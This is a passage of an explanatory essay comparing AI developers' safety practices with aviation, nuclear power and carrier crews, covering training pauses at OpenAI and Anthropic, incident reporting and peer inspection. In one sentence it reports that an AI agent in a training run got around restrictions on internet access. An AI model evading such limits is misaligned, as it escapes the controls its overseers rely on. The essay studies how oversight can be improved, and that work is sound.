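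The summer's pauses in training are evidence on the other side. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

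A company that cared only about speed would not have made these sacrifices. But the companies made them after accidents, and each decided for itself when to resume. In September OpenAI paused again, according to the Press Trust of India, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. That could mean that the August reforms had failed, or that the company had become quicker to stop. A count of similar events that staff caught early would help to distinguish the two, as it would have on the carriers.

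The pauses also show that AI developers have more potential slack than reactor operators. Developers can stop a training run without endangering anyone, and most tests have no natural deadline. In Perrow's terms, the technology is loosely coupled at this stage, but commercial pressure removes the slack and tightens the coupling. Managers, investors and governments could loosen it again. This favours the Berkeley view that organization matters, but only for models still in the developer's hands, because stopping a model is much harder once customers depend on it or criminals have a copy.

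### Who reports, and who listens

Aircraft carrier crews praised a junior sailor who called a halt, and airlines let staff report mistakes without punishment. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, says that aviation investigates to prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame, and that this rule is especially relevant to AI.

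There are signs of such openness. OpenAI published embarrassing details, and METR had access to the agents' unedited reasoning. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to record them systematically and open the most serious to independent researchers. But little public evidence shows whether employees gain or lose by raising an alarm. At OpenAI, a team noticed the first signs of trouble in May and the warning went no further, which could reflect fear, overwork or uncertainty about whom to tell.

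Freedom from blame is also a problem when outsiders are harmed. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, quoted in the same Los Angeles Times column as Altman, objects that many people treat OpenAI's statements that it intended no harm as settling the matter. Aviation manages both learning and accountability by separating them. Safety investigators look for causes, while courts and regulators can still hold an airline responsible.

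American nuclear companies built a similar arrangement after Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant would destroy public confidence in all of them, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from different companies inspect one another's plants. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of the institute's advisory board, who has an interest in its reputation, recommends it as a model and credits it with making the industry safer and more profitable. He attributes its success to the industry itself supplying the best experts. In other self-regulating industries, such as finance and aviation, he thinks firms act mainly from fear of a disaster and of stricter government rules.

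AI companies may lack both experts for the reviews and fear of government intervention. In his view, the US government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, and few firms will want to lend out key employees or expose their designs to competitors. He suggests staffing the reviews with engineers who already worry about keeping AI under control, and paying them well enough to stay.
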